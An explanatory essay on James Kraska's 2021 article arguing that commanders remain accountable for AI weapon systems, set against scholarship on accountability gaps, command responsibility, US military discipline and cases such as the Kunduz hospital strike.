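# James Kraska's "Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict" (2021)

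## What is the article, and what problem does it address?

James Kraska, a professor at the US Naval War College, argues that weapons using artificial intelligence (AI) leave no gap in accountability, because military commanders are always accountable for the weapons their command uses, however much of an attack a machine carries out. Commanders answer to military and civilian superiors, who can impose political, institutional and legal sanctions.

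James Kraska's *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) begins on page 407 of volume 97 of *International Law Studies*. Kraska had posted the text as forthcoming by 30 January 2021. The Naval War College, which teaches senior officers in Newport, Rhode Island, publishes the journal, which first appeared in 1895. Its editors describe it as peer-reviewed and say that government legal advisers and military attorneys regularly rely on it. They also state that contributors do not necessarily speak for the Navy or the US government, so the article is Kraska's reading of the law, not a statement of American policy.

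Kraska was editing the journal when it published his article. His curriculum vitae at the U.S. Naval War College lists him as General Editor from 2012, and the biographical note under a call for articles by Kraska (2021), due in May of that year, gives his title as Editor-in-Chief. James Crisfield has since taken over, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Stockton Center for International Law* page. Kraska's role has no bearing on whether the argument is right, but it is relevant to readers who take peer review as a sign of outside scrutiny.

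Most of Kraska's work concerns the law of the sea and naval warfare. He holds the college's chair in international maritime law, teaches the law of the sea at Harvard, and previously served as a Navy lawyer at sea commands and in the Pentagon. He came to AI weapons through earlier work on uncrewed systems, publishing on "uninhabited" military operations in 1998 and on the law of unmanned naval systems in 2010.

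### What AI does in a weapon

This account of Kraska's argument relies on his abstract and on scholars who cite him. The abstract begins with how AI helps a force combine data from sensors working in different bands of the spectrum, such as visible light and infrared, into a single picture of the battlefield. The software then helps to positively identify a target, track it, select it for attack and engage it with the most suitable means. Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to striking it the kill chain, and "closing" the chain means carrying it through to the strike. The accountability concern in the abstract is that if machines do more to link these steps, humans may no longer answer for the result.

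How serious the worry is depends on the human's role. In decision support, software recommends and a person decides. Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which Scharf and Bazzy discuss in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (2026), are decision-support systems that propose targets for officers to approve. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The essay *Controlling Command* notes that armed forces now use AI in both roles. Kraska's term "AI weapon system" covers both, since it includes any weapon that uses AI to sense, identify, track, select or engage targets, whether or not it is autonomous.

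Military writers often describe the same distinction in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, one "on the loop" watches and can intervene to stop it, and one "out of the loop", as the law review article *Command Responsibility* (2021) uses the phrase, can provide no input. Real systems do not fit neatly into these categories. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls autonomy "a continuum with various levels and many grey areas", in a definition quoted in Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023). Ship and base defences such as the American Phalanx and C-RAM have long fired automatically at incoming munitions, but the range of targets has since widened and more states are interested. Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that advances in AI have spread autonomous weapons among the major powers, and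 that China and Russia are putting growing resources into swarming drones.

### The accountability gap

The accountability gap is the alleged situation in which an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm and no one can be held accountable. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues at length that this gap exists. The accompanying news release, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Accountability Gap* (2015), ties the 38-page report to a United Nations meeting in Geneva on the weapons. Its openly political purpose was to urge states to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone builds them.

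The argument starts from the two parts of a crime, a criminal act and the mental state of the person who commits it (mens rea), which is usually intent or knowledge. A machine could carry out the act, for example by firing on civilians, killing a soldier who is surrendering, or launching an attack whose civilian toll is out of proportion to the military gain, but it has no intentions of its own and so could not have the required mental state. International criminal courts also try only natural persons, and Human Rights Watch adds that punishing a robot would be pointless, since it could neither suffer from a sentence nor learn from one.

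So the prosecutor must turn to the people who made or used the weapon. Nobody in the debate doubts that a commander or operator who deploys it to kill civilians is guilty in the ordinary way. But if a commander deploys it for a lawful purpose and it unexpectedly attacks a crowd, the commander neither ordered nor foresaw that attack. The programmer, who wrote the software years before, probably did not foresee it either, and the manufacturer is even less likely to have done so. Even where somebody did mean harm, Human Rights Watch expects this to be hard to prove, because operators and programmers could blame each other for the instructions that led to the deaths.

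Human Rights Watch argues that civil law would not provide accountability either. Victims would need money and technical experts to sue. In the United States, which the organization uses as its test case because American law is generally friendly to litigation, the military is also immune from suits over combat activities and acts abroad, and contractors who built the weapon to government specifications have a similar immunity. A no-fault fund could pay victims, but Human Rights Watch refuses to count this as accountability because nobody would be condemned.

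That refusal shows how much the gap depends on what accountability is meant to achieve. The report calls for punishing a specific offender, both for deterrence and as retribution for victims. It concedes that responsibility could fall "relatively easily" on the state that used the weapon, but says that personal accountability in court is missing.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, accepts much of the diagnosis but draws a different conclusion. In *War torts* (2016), she argues that war crimes require wilful conduct, which she reads to include recklessness as well as intent. She argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations that no human caused intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody should be criminally liable for them. She would make the state pay instead. Counting recklessness as wilful narrows the gap, because a commander who knows that a system confuses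 farmers with fighters and sends it into farmland anyway can then be held liable. The remaining gap covers commanders who are honestly surprised by what a system does. Crootof expects such cases to multiply as the systems grow more complex and less predictable.

Later writers have described the problem more precisely. Marta Bo's *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) defines the accountability gap as the difficulty of attributing criminal responsibility for war crimes to people who have little or no control over a weapon's targeting. Bo was replying to Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law who thinks critics have overstated the problem and compares the machines' mistakes with those of human soldiers. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that time passes between someone authorising a system and the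 system attacking, which lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what it did.

### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, military commanders and civilian superiors bear criminal liability if they fail to stop their subordinates' crimes or to punish them afterwards. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces its modern form to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom an American military commission convicted over atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. Spadaro observes that prosecutors have often fallen back on the doctrine when they could not prove that a leader ordered or assisted the crimes. Lawyers understandably turned to it when they began to worry about autonomous weapons.

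The definitions in the various treaties and court statutes share three elements:

1. a relationship of superior and subordinate;
2. the superior's knowledge, actual or constructive, that the subordinate had committed a crime or was about to;
3. the superior's failure to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it.

The superior-subordinate relationship depends on effective control, not rank alone. In its 2016 judgment against the Congolese politician and militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, the International Criminal Court described effective control as the material ability to prevent or repress the crimes or to submit the matter to the competent authorities. Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law imputes to a superior who, given the circumstances, had no good excuse for ignorance. All three elements presuppose that a subordinate has committed a crime, so it matters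 a great deal whether a weapon can count as a subordinate.

The doctrine first entered treaty law in articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I (1977), a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol is part of the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how wars are fought, which many writers call international humanitarian law. It is addressed to states, so a state whose commanders neglect these duties may itself be in breach. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, and the statutes of the earlier tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda deal instead with the guilt of individuals. The texts also differ in what they require a superior to have known.

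| Text | Knowledge required of the superior |
|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, article 86 | Knew, or had information that should have led to the conclusion that a breach was under way or coming |
| Statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | Knew or had reason to know |
| Rome Statute, article 28, military commanders | Knew or should have known |
| Rome Statute, article 28, other superiors | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |

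The difference between "had reason to know" and "should have known" can decide a case. Under the tribunals' "had reason to know" test, as Human Rights Watch explains it, commanders are liable only if they received information alarming enough to call for further inquiry. Negligently failing to find things out, without any such warning, is not enough. A colonel who never set up a reporting system, and so never heard that a platoon was shooting prisoners, may well escape liability under this test. A prosecutor would have a stronger case under the Rome Statute's "should have known" standard for military commanders, because the court could consider what a competent colonel would have discovered. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* declines to conclude from this stricter standard that a commander who has read a software system's specifications should have known what it would do,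 because a system acting at machine speed may give no warning before the harm is done.

The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I and is not a party to the Rome Statute, although it supports many of the Protocol's provisions as established American practice or customary law. For an American officer, the more direct source of punishment is the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the US statute that defines military offences and the procedures for punishing them. It is the only legal instrument Kraska names in his abstract.

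Kraska's concept of command accountability is wider than the criminal doctrine of command responsibility. Spadaro, in a footnote distinguishing Kraska from scholars who would extend command responsibility to cover machines, describes command accountability as "a broader concept" that reflects the culture and functioning of the military and includes administrative and non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. According to the abstract, the commander answers for the force's structure, weapons and tactics, and for breaches of leadership as well as of law. The commander can be accountable even if no subordinate has committed a crime. Suppose an autonomous battery misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier and kills everyone aboard, and nobody intended this or had warning of it. A court applying command responsibility would have no crime by a subordinate to start from, but the commander's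 superiors could still open an inquiry, issue a reprimand or take the command away. Human Rights Watch would say that nobody has been held accountable for those deaths in the way the victims' families are owed, while Kraska would say that the commander has been accountable for the battery since it went into service.

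## Why does Kraska say the commander always answers for the weapon?

The US Navy has long held that a captain's responsibility for the ship is absolute. If the ship runs aground while the captain is asleep, the captain still has to answer for it and may well lose the command, even though another officer was on watch. Kraska makes a claim of the same kind about weapons that use AI. He starts from the commander's position, not from what the machine can do, and his argument has six steps:

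1. Commanders are always directly and individually accountable for the methods and means of warfare they employ. (Means are weapons, and methods are ways of fighting with them.) This mostly describes how armed forces work, but the word "always" makes it partly a claim about how they ought to work, because no institution calls people to account every time.
2. AI weapon systems are among those means. This is a claim of law.
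3. Commanders are therefore accountable for overseeing, selecting and employing AI weapon systems. This is an inference and adds no new premise.
4. Military duty includes a legal obligation to obey the law of armed conflict. This is also a claim of law.
5. Military and civilian superiors can enforce that duty with political, institutional and legal sanctions. This describes military institutions, although the legal sanctions rest on a statute.
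6. AI therefore leaves no accountability gap. This conclusion depends on a view of what ought to count as accountability, namely that it is enough for commanders to answer to their superiors.

Kraska's claims about the law are the safest part of his argument. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, which Drake quotes in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, also holds that the rules on attacks bind persons and that an inanimate object cannot have an obligation, even if it can select and engage targets. Spadaro reaches a similar conclusion by considering delegation. A general can pass authority to a colonel, and the colonel to a captain, while each keeps a duty to oversee the next. But nobody can delegate authority to a weapon, because it is not a responsible agent, so the authority to use force stays with a human.

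The claim that commanders are always accountable could mean that superiors are always entitled to call a commander to account, or that they always do so. The first reading is plausible and is enough to show that somebody is answerable for every weapon. But people who complain of an accountability gap usually want to know whether anyone will face consequences, and an entitlement that superiors never use would not reassure them. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* reports that militaries often place ultimate responsibility with whoever holds "command authority", whether a human, a machine or a team of both carried out the order. Such statements are good evidence of military doctrine but weaker evidence of what happens after a bad strike.

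### Decisions made before the attack

Kraska extends the commander's accountability to force structure and tactics, so an inquiry can cover more than the moment of firing. Suppose a brigade receives a drone that its maker has tested only in the desert. The commander sends it over farmland, where it mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and kills the driver. Although nobody chose the tractor as a target, people chose to buy the drone, accept the desert tests, leave the crew untrained in its typical errors and launch it over farmland. Their superiors can question them about each of those choices.

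The US Army lawyer Matthew Miller relies on a similar point in *Command Responsibility*: commanders do not control each engagement, and their responsibility rests on their broader control of operations. If so, a commander who does not choose each of a drone's targets is in a less unusual position than critics suggest.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, uses the earlier decisions to address cases where a weapon's behavior surprises the commander. Filler argues that the law of armed conflict does not require a weapon to have intentions, but it does require commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using it. If nobody can reliably understand how a system will behave in a particular setting, commanders may not lawfully use it there, and the chain of command that authorizes its use anyway is culpable. Filler adds that AI can even make accountability easier to enforce,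 because an audit trail gives investigators evidence against the commander.

This may ask too much of commanders. The US Defense Department's ethical principle of responsibility for AI leaves the standards for judging commanders unchanged. Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* criticizes the principle for unrealistically expecting every commander to understand how AI systems work. Armed forces may also want some unpredictability because it can be an operational advantage. Filler has a good answer where the commander was free to leave the weapon behind, but it works less well for a captain whose superiors issued the drone and ordered its use. It would then be fairer to blame the senior officers who selected it. Kraska leaves room for this, since he says that senior military leaders are answerable for selecting and overseeing autonomous weapon systems as well as for employing them.

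### The legal basis

In his abstract, Kraska uses the law of armed conflict to establish what commanders must do and the Uniform Code of Military Justice to show how superiors can enforce those duties. The more specific authorities below come from the law professor Laura Dickinson, who was making her own argument about military discipline.

Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, begins with the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians and obliges states to suppress all acts contrary to it, including those that are not war crimes. According to the Red Cross commentary, states can do so through administrative and disciplinary measures. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I also requires states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches, and start "disciplinary or penal action" where appropriate. Dickinson concludes that one can fairly read these treaties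 as requiring some administrative response to lesser violations, though they don't specify its form.

American policy is more detailed. A 2006 Defense Department directive that Dickinson cites requires forces to report and investigate any possible law-of-war violation they have credible information about, and to take corrective action where appropriate. Higher commanders must therefore find out what is happening in their area so that they can intervene.

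These authorities support Kraska's view that military accountability extends beyond crime. But they concern violations and the people who commit them. None makes a commander accountable for everything a weapon does, whether or not anyone was at fault. Kraska has to base that claim on military custom and on the powers that superiors hold over their officers.

### Sanctions in the US military

Most cases begin with an inquiry by the local commander. If the facts remain unclear, a more senior officer can order an administrative investigation, which in the Army follows Regulation 15-6. An officer who had no part in the incident gathers statements and reports, then recommends corrective action, a criminal investigation or no further action. If credible allegations of a war crime emerge, the investigator must pass the matter to prosecutors.

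The most serious sanction is conviction by court-martial, a military criminal trial. A commander who has handled a weapon badly could face a charge of dereliction of duty under article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The prosecution must prove three things:

- the accused had a certain duty;
- the accused knew of the duty, or reasonably should have known of it;
- the accused failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency.

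Neglect means failing to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. This is a much lower standard than the wilful conduct that Crootof requires for a war crime. If the brigade commander had a duty to read the drone's test report and carelessly didn't, a court-martial could convict for dereliction even if the commander neither meant to harm the farmer nor knew of the risk. A commander who read the report, followed it and took every sensible precaution would not be guilty.

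Superiors also have several options short of a trial:

| Sanction | Who imposes it | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for dereliction of duty | A commander sends the case to a court-martial, where a military judge or panel decides guilt | Wilfulness, neglect or culpable inefficiency |
| Nonjudicial punishment | A commander with authority over the accused | A minor offence under the Code, with whatever fault that offence requires |
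| Administrative reprimand | A superior officer | Poor conduct or performance, which need not be an offence |
| Relief from command | A superior commander | Loss of confidence in the officer's ability to command |
| Removal from a senior post, or refusal of promotion | The president and the defense secretary, with the Senate voting on senior promotions | No fixed legal standard |

Nonjudicial punishment can include restrictions on liberty, extra duties, loss of pay or a reduction in grade, though a commander cannot use it to demote an officer. The accused can usually refuse it and demand a court-martial, unless they are serving aboard a ship. Administrative measures also include poor efficiency reports, reassignment and discharge. Dickinson stresses that these have serious consequences for the people who receive them, even though the press tends to treat anything less than prosecution as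 a failure.

Kraska's claim that the commander always answers for the weapon is therefore most plausible for the sanctions that require the least fault. A general can relieve a colonel of command because of what a weapon did, without proving that the colonel committed any offence. But the general can also do nothing, and the farmer's family cannot force the general to act.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

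An American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how these powers work after a grave mistake. Kraska does not mention the strike in his abstract, and it is at best a partial analogy for an autonomous weapon, because the aircraft's crew picked out the building. Drake classifies the aircraft, an AC-130 gunship, as semi-autonomous, while Dickinson says the incident involved neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons.

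On 3 October 2015 the gunship attacked a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). It killed 24 patients, 14 staff members and 4 caretakers, and Drake reports another 37 people injured. The intended target was a nearby site under insurgent control. The crew had taken off early, before receiving the list of protected buildings. The aircraft's video link had failed, so senior commanders could not see what the crew saw. Enemy fire then drove the gunship off course and disturbed its targeting system, and its coordinates pointed to an empty field. The crew searched by eye and chose a building that looked similar to the intended target.

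Two further checks failed. Ground forces confirmed the target although they could not see it. Senior officials had the hospital on their no-strike list but approved the attack without noticing that the coordinates matched. The gunship began firing at 2:08 a.m. and continued for 29 minutes. MSF staff contacted the US military during the attack, and their warning reached Bagram air base at 2:20. By the time officers understood the mistake, the gunship had left.

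General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, appointed another general to investigate under Regulation 15-6 and largely approved the resulting report. The investigators found that some personnel had violated the law of war, but that the attack was unintentional and the violations were not war crimes, so the military brought no criminal charges. Sixteen service members, including a general, received penalties ranging from removal from command to reprimands, counselling and retraining. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter ordered reviews of the rules of engagement, training and command systems.

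Some human rights organizations argued that the strike was a war crime and called for prosecutions. Dickinson cites a *New York Times* article that described the penalties as "unlikely to satisfy" MSF. She also discusses Eugene Fidell, a military justice expert who objected that the Pentagon had investigated behind closed doors. He wanted a court of inquiry, a more formal body that could have heard much of the evidence in public. He also proposed taking the decision to prosecute away from commanders. Congress has since given that decision to independent prosecutors for murder, manslaughter, sexual assault and some other offences, but commanders still make it for dereliction of duty.

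The finding that nobody had committed a war crime did not by itself rule out a court-martial. Dereliction of duty requires only neglect, and Drake notes that protocol required the senior officials to check the no-strike list before they confirmed the target. A court might have acquitted them, given the confusion that night. Still, there was no trial both because criminal law has limits and because the military decided against one.

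The case is mixed evidence for Kraska's argument. The military penalized people for a lethal error that it did not regard as criminal, which is the kind of accountability his critics tend to leave out. But the inquiry, as Drake describes it, attributed the errors to no one person, and the military then divided the penalties among sixteen people instead of holding a single commander accountable for the whole operation.

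### Dickinson's case for administrative accountability

Dickinson argued for non-criminal accountability three years before Kraska's article. She uses "administrative accountability" to mean the inquiries, penalties and reforms that a government can carry out within its own institutions. She thinks it suits autonomous weapons because their failures will often involve no criminal intent, and sometimes not even negligence. She also expects it to gradually affect military culture, because officials who investigate violations become a group of experts committed to the rules.

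To compare forms of accountability, she borrows six questions from Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law: who is accountable, to whom, for what, through what process, by what standard and with what consequences. Kraska answers most of them in his abstract, but he gives no standard there for deciding when a commander has failed. If a weapon kills civilians despite careful testing and supervision, it is unclear whether he thinks the commander should be punished or only has to explain what happened.

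Kraska also differs from Dickinson on who can be accountable. He insists on the individual commander, while she includes organizations. One of her examples is the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one case, it mistook a British aircraft for a missile, and a human operator accepted the identification. In the other, it tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. Unaware of the error, the crew set the system to a ready status, and because it was in automatic mode, it fired and brought down an American F-18. An expert task force studied the failures, and its report led to significant reforms. Such reforms may save more lives than a reprimand, but they do not make any commander "directly and individually accountable".

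Dickinson reports that a military investigation found no crime, negligence or recklessness and led to no discipline. However, she says it criticized a fighter pilot for rushing a decision to bomb. That does not fit an incident involving a missile battery, so the finding may come from a different friendly-fire incident.

She finds comparable systems in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, where military inquiries mainly establish facts, so Kraska's reasoning could apply to other well-organized armed forces. It would be much less convincing for a force whose superiors do not investigate their own officers, because the commander would be accountable only in theory.

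Dickinson is more cautious than Kraska about what military discipline can achieve. She says it is no "panacea", since the results depend heavily on the judgment of the officials in charge, who may lack independence and often work out of public view. She recommends a Defense Department directive on incidents with autonomous weapons that would explain which incidents may breach the law of armed conflict, when individuals should be penalized and which proceedings to use. She also wants the services to harmonize their rules and make their inquiries more independent and transparent. Kraska treats commanders as already accountable for AI weapons, whereas Dickinson thinks the military still has to build part of that accountability.

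## Can a commander be convicted for what an autonomous weapon does?

International prosecutors can charge a commander over an autonomous weapon's attack in two ways. Direct liability covers committing or ordering a war crime, and command responsibility covers failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime. Kraska's claim that there is no accountability gap does not depend on either charge succeeding. But most of his opponents are talking about criminal law, where a commander can most easily escape accountability.

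Direct liability is straightforward if the commander wanted to kill civilians, but less clear if the commander only knew that the weapon might. Crootof treats reckless deployment as an easy case, relying on the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, under which people act wilfully if they accept that a result may happen.

The International Criminal Court is stricter. Unless another provision sets a different standard, article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, which the court's judges have taken to mean virtual certainty that the result will follow. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that recklessness does not meet that test. Crootof's easy case is therefore harder than she suggests, because a commander who accepts a one-in-five chance that a weapon will attack civilians could be guilty before a court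 that punishes recklessness, but probably not before the International Criminal Court.

### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, international lawyers at the University of Sheffield, try to use command responsibility to solve the problem. Their article appeared in *International Law Studies* a year before Kraska's. It concerns autonomous cyber weapons, meaning software that selects and attacks targets on computer networks, but most of the reasoning would apply equally to a drone. Command responsibility is attractive because the Rome Statute requires only that a military commander should have known of the crimes. To use it, though, they have to show that a weapon can be a subordinate and can commit a crime.

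A commander's control over such a weapon, they argue, "resembles and replicates" command over soldiers. Soldiers also make their own decisions, but within limits set by orders, training and supervision. A commander can likewise restrict a weapon to certain targets or a certain period, watch what it does, change its instructions and withdraw it. This amounts to effective control if the commander can monitor the weapon in real time and abort an attack. It may not if the weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene or is out of contact. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, was out of contact because the facility's network had no connection to the internet.

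Buchan and Tsagourias consider whether a machine could have the mens rea for a crime, for instance by being "aware" that its target will be destroyed. They prefer the view that the prohibited act is enough without it. They compare the weapon to a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. The soldier may have an excuse, but a commander who could have prevented the killing and did not is still responsible. They also observe that commanders must intervene before a crime is complete, when nobody can yet establish what the perpetrator was thinking.

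Their position depends on a disputed view of what command responsibility punishes. If it punishes the commander's own neglect of duty, as a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the *Halilović* case, the subordinate's state of mind matters less. But article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders responsible *for* the crimes of their forces, and Spadaro cites a commentary that reports this as the prevailing view among scholars and judges.

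Spadaro rejects the comparison with soldiers. She notes that commanders can redirect, restrict and withdraw all their weapons, yet nobody proposes to treat other weapons as subordinates. Effective control is a relationship between people. The International Criminal Court listed signs of it in the Bemba case, and several of them, such as the power to promote and discipline, make no sense for a machine. Effective control also includes the ability to punish crimes or refer them to the authorities. A commander can do neither with a weapon, so Spadaro concludes that the relationship the doctrine requires does not exist.

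Buchan and Tsagourias partly answer this by arguing that a commander could fulfil the duty by correcting the software or taking the weapon out of service, because the court defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining. Spadaro replies that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly serves any purpose of punishment. That goes a little too far, since one purpose she lists is incapacitation, which switching off a weapon achieves. But switching it off gives victims no retribution and doesn't deter anyone.

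She has a better reply to the example of the impaired soldier. Soldiers have such excuses only in exceptional circumstances, whereas a machine can never have mens rea. She therefore insists on an underlying crime with all its elements, including the mental one. This requirement also protects commanders whose human subordinates operate the weapon. If the weapon's autonomy prevents the operator from having the intent or knowledge that the crime requires, the operator has committed no crime for which a superior could be responsible.

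That protection weakens once a weapon has malfunctioned and caused a violation, because both the operator and the superior are then on notice. If the operator uses the faulty weapon again with the mental state that the war crime requires, a superior who knew or should have known and did nothing can be convicted. To avoid conviction, the superior may have to ground the system until it is repaired.

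Spadaro gives the more convincing account of the law as it stands. A court that followed Buchan and Tsagourias would have to count software among a commander's "forces" and drop the requirement that the supposed perpetrator have a guilty mind. Even then, their theory would help least with highly autonomous weapons, which cause the most concern, because they accept that a reasonable commander may be unable to foresee what such a weapon will do. They also exonerate commanders who assess the available information reasonably but reach the wrong conclusion. But they add that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon that is untested, unpredictable or uncontrollable in its surroundings. That shifts the blame to the decision to launch, much as Filler does.

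### Commanders who had no warning

Crootof's hard case is one in which a weapon causes a serious violation although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. The commander then lacks the mens rea for direct liability, and command responsibility usually requires that the commander had some kind of warning.

*Blaškić*, an appeal at the Yugoslavia tribunal, shows most clearly why warning matters. The judges applied the "had reason to know" test and held that knowing of any risk, however low, was not enough to convict. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Samarjeet Malik and colleagues use the case against the argument that commanders who know what a weapon can do should have known what it would do. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard gives prosecutors more room to make that argument, but they would have to make it without relying on *Blaškić*, and a weapon acting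 at machine speed may still give its commander no warning.

Crootof agrees that a weapon's general unpredictability cannot count as notice. Soldiers are unpredictable too, so commanders would otherwise always be on notice that their troops might commit crimes. She also repeats Human Rights Watch's question of whether one robot's unlawful attack puts the commander on notice about that robot only or about every robot with the same programming. There is a good case for the wider answer, because copies of the same software are likely to share a defect, whereas one soldier's crime is little evidence of what the next soldier will do.

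One remedy would be to punish negligence as a war crime, which Azerbaijan and the Netherlands already allow in their domestic law. Crootof opposes this. She argues that fatal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal, and prosecutors would either bring no cases or choose them for political reasons. She also doubts that states could confine the rule to autonomous weapons, because it is hard to justify punishing a careless drone launch but not an equally careless artillery strike. Finally, she argues that it would be unjust to convict people for what they could not predict.

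Her warning about turning every commander into a criminal is exaggerated, because legislators could require gross negligence, a standard she says tribunals already come close to applying to superiors. The objection about injustice is stronger, but it applies only to commanders who took proper care, so it doesn't justify excusing one who never opened the test report.

Crootof would instead hold the state responsible and require it to make full reparation. Her term "war tort" means a serious violation of the law of armed conflict that makes a state responsible, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime. She compares this with how domestic tort law developed to deal with industrial accidents, by regulating useful but dangerous activities and compensating the injured without treating the activity as a crime. A state could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software. *Democratic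 Accountability for Autonomous Systems* explains that the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, is attributable to the state no matter who or what carried out the attack.

In a later article with the same main title, Crootof extends her criticism to the law of armed conflict as a whole. Nobody is liable for unintended, lawful harm to civilians, whatever weapon causes it. Autonomous weapons may therefore widen an existing gap.

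### Is the gap any worse than with human soldiers?

Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics make too much of this gap. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that fear, bias and fatigue distort soldiers' decisions so badly that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than people do. Marta Bo's *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* sets out his argument that human soldiers also leave accountability gaps. If a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the soldier who fired it without suspecting a fault is not a criminal. Neither is a soldier who attacks a vehicle in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank. For Heller, autonomous weapons create a problem only if they leave a larger gap than human soldiers do, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets.

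Bo agrees that the law already lets many mistakes go unpunished, but she denies that this is inevitable. She attributes it partly to laws that focus on intended harm and governments that lack the will to pursue anything else. She also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare the two gaps. There are few statistics on human targeting errors, and armed forces mostly use AI in teams with people, where human and machine errors cause one another. As an example, she cites a press report on Israel's Lavender system in which one source said that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was male. If such a strike kills the wrong person, it makes little sense to ask whether the human or the machine made the mistake.

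Even with good statistics, people could disagree about whether to count the number or the share of attacks for which no one could be convicted. Suppose that soldiers in a war would wrongly attack 100 civilian vehicles, 20 of them recklessly, while autonomous weapons would wrongly attack 50, only one of them because of a commander's recklessness. In a court that punishes recklessness, the number of attacks for which no one could be convicted would fall from 80 to 49, but their share would rise from 80 to 98 percent. Heller would reasonably prefer the machines, because fewer people would die. Someone who cares about impunity could still say that the accountability gap had grown, because a larger share of wrongful attacks would go unpunished.

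Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends the comparison as an empirical question that studies of human decision-making and shooting accuracy can help answer. He puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. His rejoinder does not address Bo's argument about accountability. It also gives Kraska little support, because Heller accepts that some deaths will have no culprit and argues only that this is nothing new.

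As people supervise more and attack less, Bo expects prosecutors to charge them more often with failing to intervene, and courts to ask what risks they could foresee. Her prediction was untested when she wrote, because nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting.

### A loitering munition hits a truck

Whether a commander can be convicted depends heavily on what the commander knew. In a hypothetical case, a colonel orders a crew to launch a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it detects a target, then dives into it and explodes. The crew sets it to attack armoured vehicles within a ten-kilometre square, but it hits a civilian truck and kills the driver.

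| What happened before the launch | Direct liability | Command responsibility | Military discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The colonel ignored test failures | Possible where recklessness is enough, unlikely at the International Criminal Court | Yes for Buchan and Tsagourias if the colonel had effective control of the munition, no for Spadaro | Strong case for dereliction of duty and relief from command |
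| (b) The same model had made a similar error | As in (a), with evidence from actual combat | As in (a), except that Spadaro would also allow it if the crew committed a crime | Strong case for dereliction of duty and relief from command |
| (c) Testing was sound and there was no warning | No | No | No offence, but superiors can investigate or relieve the colonel |

In case (a), the munition had mistaken trucks for armoured vehicles in one test out of five. The colonel read the report and ordered the launch anyway, without telling the crew. A court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt could convict the colonel directly, but the International Criminal Court requires virtual certainty, and a one-in-five risk is far from that. For Spadaro, command responsibility would fail because the crew knew nothing of the tests and so committed no crime. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat the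 munition itself as the subordinate, and they say that technical reports of defective software should alert a commander.

An American court-martial could convict the colonel of dereliction without proof of a war crime. Crootof notes that US military law also punishes unlawful killings that result from culpable negligence, and in some circumstances from a simple lack of due care. Prosecutors might not bring such a charge over a death in combat, but unlike a dereliction charge, it would address the driver's death.

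In case (b), another munition of the same model had hit a tractor a week earlier. The colonel and the crew knew, but nobody corrected the software or chose a safer area. On the reasoning that Spadaro accepts, the crew can now be guilty too, and the colonel through them. Knowing about the earlier error would not be enough to convict them, because the crew would still need the mens rea for the war crime, and one error hardly makes another virtually certain. The prosecution's chances would improve with each further mistake the unit ignored.

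If the colonel had taken command only after the tractor strike, Buchan and Tsagourias would still require the colonel to deal with the strike. International courts have so far refused to hold new commanders responsible for crimes committed under their predecessors, but using the same munition again would be the colonel's own failure.

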